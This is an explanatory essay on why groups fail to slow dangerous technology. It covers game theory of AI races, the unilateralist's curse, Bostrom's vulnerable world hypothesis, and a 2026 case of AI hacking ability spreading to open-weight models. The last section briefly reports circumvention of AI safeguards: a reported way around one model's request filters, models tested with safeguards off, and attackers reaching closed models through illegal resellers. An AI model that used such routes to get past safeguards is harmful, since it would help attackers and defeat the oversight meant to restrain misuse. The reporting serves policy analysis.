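# Coordination failure and catastrophic technology: whether dangerous development can be slowed

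## Why groups fail to restrain a danger they all recognize

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone than one they could have reached by acting together. In the textbook example, shepherds ruin a shared pasture by each adding one more animal. An arms race that leaves every state poorer and no safer is another example. Economists and political scientists study such outcomes with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Coordination failures matter most with technologies that could cause a catastrophe, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones), because people may not get a second chance to coordinate.

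AI is the current example of a danger that people recognize but fail to restrain. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 US adults polled in September 2026, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, said AI is developing too quickly, while 8% said too slowly. Many of the people who build AI have similar worries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for an international framework that could slow development.

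Groups fail to restrain a danger they all recognize partly because most people have no say in how fast the technology develops. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper that compares coordination failures across many fields, cites the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's remark that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. This can't be the only reason, because some of those with leverage say they also want to slow down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that pacing AI is "in everyone's interest" (Axios), and the petition's signers said that competitive pressure keeps any single lab from slowing down alone.

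### Two developers, two tables

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide once whether to restrain themselves or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below say how good each outcome is for them, with A's payoff first. In a prisoner's dilemma they look like this:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Either way, A gets one point more by racing, so A races. The same is true for B, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because A does better by racing even if A is certain that B will restrain. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither side gains by switching alone.

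The assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, differs in one number. Racing alone now pays 2 instead of 4:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A now does best to restrain as well, getting 3 instead of 2. If B races, A still does best to race, getting 1 instead of 0. So there are two equilibria, a good one where both restrain and a bad one where both race, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects of the other. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraint is then worth 3*q* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Restraint is better only when *q* is above one half. Two developers who would both be glad to stop can therefore race because each doubts the other. The worse it is to restrain alone, the more trust is needed.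 If A got −2 instead of 0 for restraining alone, it would need to be more than 75% confident that B would restrain.

### Which game is it?

The answer depends a good deal on how dangerous the race is. Suppose that racing, by one developer or both, carries some chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with 0. In the first table, a 25% chance lowers the expected value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint. A 50% chance lowers it to 2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

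Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the dangers of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, make a race to build it an assurance game, in which restraint can be sound strategy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise disputes the view, which it attributes to those who favor racing, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan, by contrast, argues that racing is plausibly the better choice whatever rivals do, but does not claim to have established this.

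Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a fuller model. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop the technology, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, the greater the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

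Disagreement about the danger is therefore a problem in itself, because one unworried developer is enough to make both race. Say A believes that racing is very dangerous and has the payoffs of the second table, while B is unworried and has those of the first. B will race whatever A does. A can see this, so A races too, to get 1 instead of 0. Dasdan uses the same payoffs to prove that the mutual race is then the only equilibrium, although both would still prefer mutual restraint.

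It is also possible that no coordination failure exists. If both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, which game theorists call Deadlock, an agreement to slow down would offer neither of them anything. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts out this way, because two unsafe players do better than two safe ones in any single round. Over the whole race, two safe players earn 59 points each and two unsafe players earn 68 each, minus their expected loss from the accumulated risk. Safety becomes the better joint outcome once that risk exceeds about 13%. So somebody who thinks the danger is slight isn't irrational to reject a slowdown, and better evidence about the danger might change their mind, but more diplomacy won't.

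### One out of many

Both tables have two players. With more players, a different problem appears, even without rivalry. When any one of them can take a step alone, the one most optimistic about it decides for everyone whether it is taken. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Ten labs might each consider releasing a method that is in fact harmful. If each studies the question honestly and independently but has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That leaves a 65% chance that at least one lab goes ahead. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* for *N* actors who each err with probability *p*, so with fifty labs at the same error rate it is above 99%. To keep the risk for ten labs down to 10%, each would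 have to err only about 1% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the labs make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the figure would be closer to 10%. Real cases presumably fall in between.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland, though nobody in the example was greedy or malicious.

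The paper offers several remedies. The actors can pool what they know before deciding. If they can't, each can demand stronger evidence than it would if it were alone, because if it is the only one in favor, it has probably made a mistake. Or they can leave the decision to the group. In the ten-lab example, requiring six votes out of ten would reduce the chance of a wrong decision from 65% to about 0.015%, again assuming independent errors.

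The obvious objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that a vote could include outsiders who would have backed Ellsberg. They also concede that there may have been too little independent action in earlier ages. The objection seems weakest for irreversible steps, where one bad outcome could outweigh many good ones.

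The same arithmetic makes agreements harder to reach. If a sound treaty needs all ten parties to ratify it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it.

### Three failures that need different remedies

It helps to keep three kinds of failure apart, because a cure for one may do nothing for another.

In a race between a few powerful actors, each can identify its rivals, monitor them to some extent, and negotiate with them. To show restraint, they need a reason to trust each other or, in a prisoner's dilemma, a penalty that makes racing alone worse than holding back.

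Misuse by one of many actors is harder to prevent by agreement, since an agreement among 99 actors does not bind the hundredth. Shared information and group decisions help against honest mistakes, but not against someone who wants to do harm. The remaining options are to keep the dangerous ability from most actors, catch misuse early, or build defenses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis draws heavily on this kind of failure. It says that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

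The third kind is harm spread so widely that nobody has reason to prevent it. Suppose an action benefits the person who takes it by 1 and does 10 of harm, shared equally across the group. In a group of five, the person who acts gains 1 but loses 2, so people refrain. In a group of a hundred, that person loses only 0.1, so everyone acts, and each person gains 1 and loses 10. Antibiotic use is a real example. Doctors, patients and farmers each benefit from using antibiotics freely, and the resistance that follows harms everyone. Trust is little use among millions of strangers, so a tax, a subsidy or a rule that changes what each person gains or loses has better prospects.

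Real cases mix races with spread-out harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that compete for a commercial prize while each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. In the model, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule set to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months. If development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing only the contest for the prize eliminates over 90% of the extra risk from racing. If that chance is 25%, it eliminates 69%. The contest's share looks smaller when the spread-out harm is dealt with first, because a lab that ignores most of the danger also gives the prize more weight. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk in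 the first case and 44% in the second. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. One lab's restraint also achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

### Pausing and pacing

Proposals to slow a technology call for either a pause, which stops capability development for a set time or until a condition is met, or pacing, which deliberately slows development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asks for pacing so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up, and expects that progress "will still seem fast". In their petition, the employees ask for tools to control the speed of development but not for a pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Usage varies, though, and Gan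 counts a pause as one way of pacing.

Pausing and pacing act on different dangers. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows from the danger of using today's models. A pause removes the first danger while it lasts, but the second continues and shrinks only as safety research progresses. Pacing reduces the first danger without ending it, and may delay development less than one would expect, because the stock of compute (the chips, data centers and electricity behind AI) keeps growing. In Gan's model, a lab that halves the share of its compute going to capability research reaches the same point in about 22 months instead of 18. Pacing also looks harder to verify, since an inspector has to measure how fast development is going rather than confirm that it has stopped.

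### What a coordination tool has to do

A coordination tool is an institution, legal device or technology that helps parties reach an agreement and keep it. The parties have to find an agreement, make it, check that it is being kept and enforce it.

To find an agreement, developers have to work out which terms each side would prefer to a race. In an assurance game, each of two developers would hold back if the other did. But if each believes the other would race regardless, as in a prisoner's dilemma, both will race needlessly. Honest information about what the other side wants may be all they need to avoid this.

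An agreement binds the parties together, so that nobody has to go first and risk the payoff of 0 for restraining alone. An assurance contract, for example, is a pledge that binds its signers only if enough others sign.

Checking matters because developers meet more than once. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer that cheats gains 1 point now (4 instead of 3). If the other side notices and returns to racing for good, the cheater loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). By a formula Dasdan gives for this arrangement, if cheating is always detected, restraint holds as long as each side values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. If only one breach in ten is detected, each side must value the next round at least five sixths as much. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since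 a cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. And if a secret lead could decide the race, there would be no later rounds in which to punish the cheater.

Enforcement changes the payoffs. A fine of 2 on a developer that breaks an agreement and races alone turns the first table into the second, where trust is enough to sustain restraint. If the fine falls on every developer that races, each gets −1 from a mutual race, and restraint is the better choice whatever the other side does. A government can impose such a fine within its own country. No authority stands above states, so the only penalty for breaking an agreement between them may be that the others start racing again.

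## Bostrom's vulnerable world: the argument that misuse becomes likely

New technology may put a catastrophe within reach of many more people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn holds at least one black ball.

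### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of reactors and bombs. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass.

Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the US government had then banned nuclear physics, students and professors shut out of their field would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have discovered it on their own. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would have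 remained for a long time. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under a regime of informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, society breaks up into factions that fight with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one.

### The hypothesis and its types

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. Today, 15% of the population is about 1.2 billion people. That share is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the 1918 flu combined. He sets the threshold below extinction because a smaller catastrophe could justify drastic steps to prevent it.

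The hypothesis applies to a world in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that over 99% of people strongly oppose. The world also has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. Many people act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

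Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people who want it can bring it about | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful actors have a strong incentive to use a devastating technology | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first survives largely unharmed |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain from doing slight harm | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C |
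| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and its users cause devastation by accident | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter |

Type 2a covers races between powerful actors. Bostrom includes the race to superintelligence, in which a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. In Type 0, even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead because they wrongly expect more benefit than harm, so it is not a coordination failure.

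Type 1 is misuse, and it depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success would be enough to devastate civilization. If almost anyone could destroy a city in an afternoon, hundreds of people might do so independently.

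### The argument in steps

For misuse, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Technological development will continue.
2. If it does, it will at some point enable many individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction.
3. A few of those who are able will also be willing.
4. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states will fail to stop enough of them.
5. Defenses that make the attacks survivable will not arrive in time.
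6. So the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely, unless civilization leaves that condition.

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Let *N* be the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe, *p* the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and *d* the share of attempts that somebody stops. In one year, a given actor causes no catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *d*). If the actors behave independently, the chance that none of them succeeds in *T* years is

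(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^(*NT*) ≈ exp(−*Np*(1 − *d*)*T*)

when *p* is small. The product *Np*(1 − *d*) is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

If 1,000 actors are able to cause a catastrophe, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in any year, and nobody stops them, the hazard rate is 1% a year. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then about 90% over a decade and 37% over a century, and a catastrophe becomes as likely as not after ln 2 / 0.01, or about 69 years. This requires little malice, since on average there is only one attempt per century.

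Now let the number of able actors double every year, because the technique gets cheaper or AI supplies the missing expertise. The hazard adds up to *Np*(1 − *d*)(2^*T* − 1)/ln 2 over *T* years. Setting that equal to ln 2 gives a median wait of about 5.6 years. These are the median waits for different rates of growth, with and without effective policing:

| Number of able actors | No attempts stopped | 99% of attempts stopped |
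|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1,000 | 69 years | 6,900 years |
| Doubles every ten years | 25 years | 89 years |
| Doubles every year | 5.6 years | 12.2 years |

Stopping 99% of attempts makes the wait for a catastrophe a hundred times longer if the number stays fixed, but adds less than seven years if the number doubles every year, because seven doublings more than make up for a hundredfold cut. Stopping 99.99% adds about seven more years. To keep the hazard rate constant, the share of attempts that the police miss would have to halve each year. Such growth can't last, since a group of 1,000 that doubles yearly would include everyone on Earth after about 23 years, but in this example the catastrophe probably comes well before that.

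Sotos (2017) applied the same logic to the lifetime of civilizations. His model, published in a journal as *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), multiplies *E*, the number of people able to end a civilization with biotechnology, by *P*, the yearly chance that any one of them does so. The median lifetime is then about 0.7/(*EP*), the same formula as above with policing already counted in *P*. Sotos estimates *E* using data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and calculates a median lifetime of decades to centuries for human civilization, even with optimistic values for *P*. The estimate of *E* is the weak point, because a publication record is weak evidence of who could end civilization.

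Half the civilizations in the model survive one median lifetime, and a quarter survive two. After 80 median lifetimes, only one in 10^24 is left. Sotos suggests that this could explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens. But the result requires that no civilization escapes the danger. If one in a thousand brought its hazard rate close to zero early on, about one in a thousand would survive no matter how much time passed.

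### Able and willing

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion, that would be over 8,000 people. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom also notes that two organized groups, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them.

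Even so, willing people are dangerous only if they are also able, and few people may be both. Today, most of the people best able to make a dangerous pathogen have trained for years and work alongside colleagues who might notice. Many terrorists want something that a government could grant or refuse, so bargaining and deterrence have some effect on them. Those who want destruction for its own sake are fewer, and probably worse organized. All this suggests that *p* is low for now. It is less reassuring about a technique that anyone can use, because the people able to use it would then be no different from the general population.

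The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. If 1,000 people had been able to cause one for the past 30 years, and *p* were 1 in 100,000, there would still be a 74% chance that none of them had tried.

Bostrom doubts that having fewer willing people would help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk of a Type 1 devastation by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a given black ball would require. The number could be anywhere from one to thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual is a change of only about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so it makes a difference in few cases. But his estimate covers only whether devastation happens, not when. In the formula, halving *p* doubles the wait if *N* is fixed, and that time could be used to build defenses.

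Ćirković is more hopeful in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, so resisting them and deradicalizing people would shrink it. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The mechanism is believable, but a fictional example is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

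### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but Bostrom expects a first nuclear attack to make others more likely, since everyone would then have the idea in mind. Whether imitation makes things worse depends on how many attacks it takes to devastate civilization. In the "easy nukes" scenario it takes hundreds, so imitators matter a great deal, although the first few attacks would also give governments a reason to act and perhaps some time to do it. If a single release of a pathogen is enough, imitators come too late to matter. Clustering the same number of attempts would then lengthen the wait for devastation. If attempts came in batches of ten, with the same average number per century and none of them stopped, the median wait would rise from 69 years to 690.

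Uncertainty about *p* is a different problem, because it affects every actor and every year at once. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or zero. The chance of escaping disaster for a thousand years is then about 50%, but putting the average of the two values into the formula gives less than 1%. The formula can therefore make eventual disaster look much more certain than the evidence allows, and Sotos's long-run figures have the same weakness.

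### Attack and defense

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that faster progress might be safer even if the urn holds black balls. Most dangerous technologies have possible antidotes. For example, cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could each defeat an engineered pathogen. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, drawing several balls at once raises the chance that the antidote comes out no later than the danger. If the danger comes out first, faster drawing shortens the wait for the antidote.

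A reply to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered. A defense may have to work everywhere and all the time, while an attacker may need to succeed only once, in one place. Suppose a vaccine technology arrives ten years after the pathogen it defeats and takes another ten years to reach everyone. With a hazard rate of 1% a year, the risk over those 20 years is about 18%. Doubling the speed of discovery would cut the wait for the vaccine to five years but still leave ten years of distribution, so the risk would fall only to about 14%. Tabarrok answers that a technology should count as an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when both arrive together. This definition meets the objection, but it makes it much less obvious that every black ball has an antidote.

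Bostrom's alternative is differential technological development, or slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. In the vaccine example, delaying the pathogen by 20 years would remove the risk. He would also discourage work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Tabarrok objects that nobody can foresee the distant effects of research, and that bans tend to restrict the wrong people. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers would stop companies that want to fuel power stations but do much less to stop North Korea.

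Somebody has to identify the black balls in advance to know what to delay. Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on each other, much like the technology trees in strategy games. He concedes that critics may find the task too complex, but notes that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible. The map might itself be dangerous. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suspects that merely naming a destructive technology can do much to bring it about. He observes that early warnings about the dangers of AI seem to have inspired several people to start what became leading AI companies.

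### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

Nielsen, a physicist by training, calls cheap and simple ways to cause immense destruction "recipes for ruin", and thinks that much of the disagreement over catastrophic risk is about whether they exist. He proposes a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. It is the view that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. Nielsen held this view implicitly for most of his life but now doubts it. He complains that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious and never argue for it.

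Nielsen illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary planet that has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, each grain coated in a thin inert layer. Fire would be almost unknown there. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and a strong spark to start a blaze that might consume everything in its path. Nielsen has checked only the basics of the chemistry, but the example still shows why a safe past is poor evidence of a safe future. People rarely discover new weapons by chance and usually find them by searching with a better understanding of nature.

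Tabarrok says statistics cannot settle whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true until somebody draws a black ball or the urn is empty. Nielsen agrees that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies and how they combine. Even if a cheap invention wiped out humanity, that would not prove extinction had been nearly inevitable. He thinks knowledge can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible, and he counts fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons in its favor because nobody could easily have foreseen them.

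The opposite complaint is that the hypothesis is trivial. A Type 1 vulnerability by definition makes devastation extremely likely by default, so anyone who replies that vaccines would prevent the devastation is denying that the vulnerability exists. The hypothesis also has no time limit, and with any constant hazard rate above zero, disaster becomes nearly certain eventually. At 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance reaches 99% after about 460,000 years, and a risk that low would hardly justify emergency measures now. Bostrom also does not say exactly how far civilization must move from the semi-anarchic condition, so a believer could explain any long survival by saying that it had moved far enough. The claim becomes substantive and open to argument when someone names a technology and a period, and estimates *N*, *p* and *d*.

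### Policing, world government and the fear of tyranny

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Halting all technological development would be nearly impossible and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would help a little at best. The remaining two are extremely effective preventive policing, which mainly addresses Type 1 vulnerabilities, and effective global governance, which mainly addresses Type 2a.

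To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. It would need to be very accurate. If one person in a million is a plotter, and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000, it flags a hundred innocent people for every plotter. He thinks the public would probably accept jailing people at that ratio after the loss of a few great cities.

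Policing at home is not enough if other states don't do the same. If 1% of the actors capable of an attack live where nobody watches them, the world can't stop more than 99% of attempts, however good the police are elsewhere. Some states might refuse to police this way because they value privacy, and Bostrom writes that even one refusal would be unacceptable if a single attack could kill billions. He also argues against waiting for the danger to appear, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a treaty may take decades, while the warning might come only days or hours ahead.

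The main objection is that these remedies risk tyranny, which could itself be a catastrophe. Tabarrok points out that states have caused the man-made disasters that came closest to Bostrom's 15% threshold, often by killing their own people. A global state would face no rivals, and it would have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it a reason to crush dissent. Even if strict measures were needed only during an unusually dangerous period, a government with such powers might not want to give them up afterward.

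Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who gets to speak for humanity. They warn that security measures taken in humanity's name could become the work of a global elite and extend the existing hierarchy among states. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* uses "response risk" to mean the danger that a remedy does humanity more harm than good. Ćirković adds that surveillance could radicalize people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual. How much that matters depends on how well the surveillance works. If it stops half of all attempts, a doubling of *p* cancels the benefit, but if it stops 99%, *p* would have to rise a hundredfold to cancel it.

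Bostrom shares many of these worries. In his paper, he warns of despotism, conformity and a world government that a bad ideology could capture permanently, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. Futurism reports that he told a TED audience there were "huge downsides and indeed massive risks" to mass surveillance and global governance. Readers disagree about how far he recommends these measures. Several told Tabarrok that Bostrom only analyzes them, but Tabarrok pointed to the paper's policy summary, according to which a general ability to cope with such inventions would require worldwide surveillance in real time.

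Bostrom and Nielsen both consider how to make surveillance less dangerous, though neither offers a working design. Bostrom suggests a system that works only if several independent parties consent, and that reveals only the information each decision requires. Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial", detecting catastrophic threats with strong guarantees that it protects liberty. He finds it encouraging that past systems had little outside oversight, because obvious improvements remain untried.

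Coordination can also improve without a world government. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposes protecting humanity through mutual restraint and resilience, with nation states and global institutions as the main actors. This may also be easier to achieve, since states left out of an emerging world government would have strong reasons to resist it. Bostrom's own argument requires only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone opposes and to settle the few disputes that could devastate civilization, and he says that states need not cooperate on much else.

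He also lists partial measures that existing governments could take, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, or a rule that only a few closely monitored companies may synthesize DNA. In the formula, such measures lower *N* or *p*, or raise *d*. Three measures that each halved the hazard rate would together cut it to an eighth. If the number of able actors doubles every ten years, this cut would extend the median wait from 25 years to 53. If the number doubles every year, the wait would grow only from 5.6 years to 8.6.

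## AI-assisted hacking in 2026: how a dangerous ability spread

How much time such measures can gain depends on how fast the number of capable actors grows. Computer hacking offers an unusually good measure of that growth. In April 2026 an AI company held back a model because of its skill at hacking, and by November anyone could download a model that did about as well in tests. The attacks of 2026 were far smaller than the disasters Bostrom has in mind, so the case is evidence of how fast a dangerous ability spreads but not of how much damage it could do.

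### A model for defenders only

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model, but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic predicted that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely.

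Skeptics suspected that Mythos Preview's hacking abilities were exaggerated. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes exploiting known flaws from finding new ones. On an index built from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploiting known flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding new flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw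 and raised four false alarms.

Anthropic could decide who used its own model, but it could not control how long it would be the only company to have one, and OpenAI was close behind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a simulated company network on which a complete attack involves 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten.

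### From restricted to downloadable

The first wide release came two months later, on June 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model, released to selected defenders as Mythos 5 and to everyone as Fable 5. Fable 5 came with separate AI systems that watch for risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a method that would broadly defeat these safeguards and found none, although AISI made progress toward one in a short test.

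On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to cut off every customer to comply. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the company had seen the method reveal only minor flaws that were already known. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by July 1.

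Whether or not the order was justified, it shows that a government can have a closed model withdrawn almost immediately. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numerical values that make it work. Users can run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and share copies.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

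The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it is the first open model to reach that level. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5. Each success cost about $42, and K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Ten attempts are too few to compare the models precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated networks also had no human defenders.

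| 2026 | Event | Months since the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Selected defenders get Mythos Preview | 0 |
| June 9 | The public gets Fable 5, with safeguards | 2 |
| September | UK officials begin to see a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks | 5 |
| November | Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro | 7 |

So the restriction gave defenders about two months before a model of the same class went on general sale, and about seven months before a comparable one was available without enforceable safeguards. The second interval is five months if counted from the release of Mythos 5 in June. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar lag for another Chinese open model, GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's index of hacking tests.

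The most capable models have meanwhile improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro ever succeeded. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to match today's closed ones in 2027.

### The autumn attacks

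In November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the rise to attackers combining automated tools made for authorized security testing with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A reseller stands between the attacker and the AI company, which makes it harder for the company to know whom to ban.

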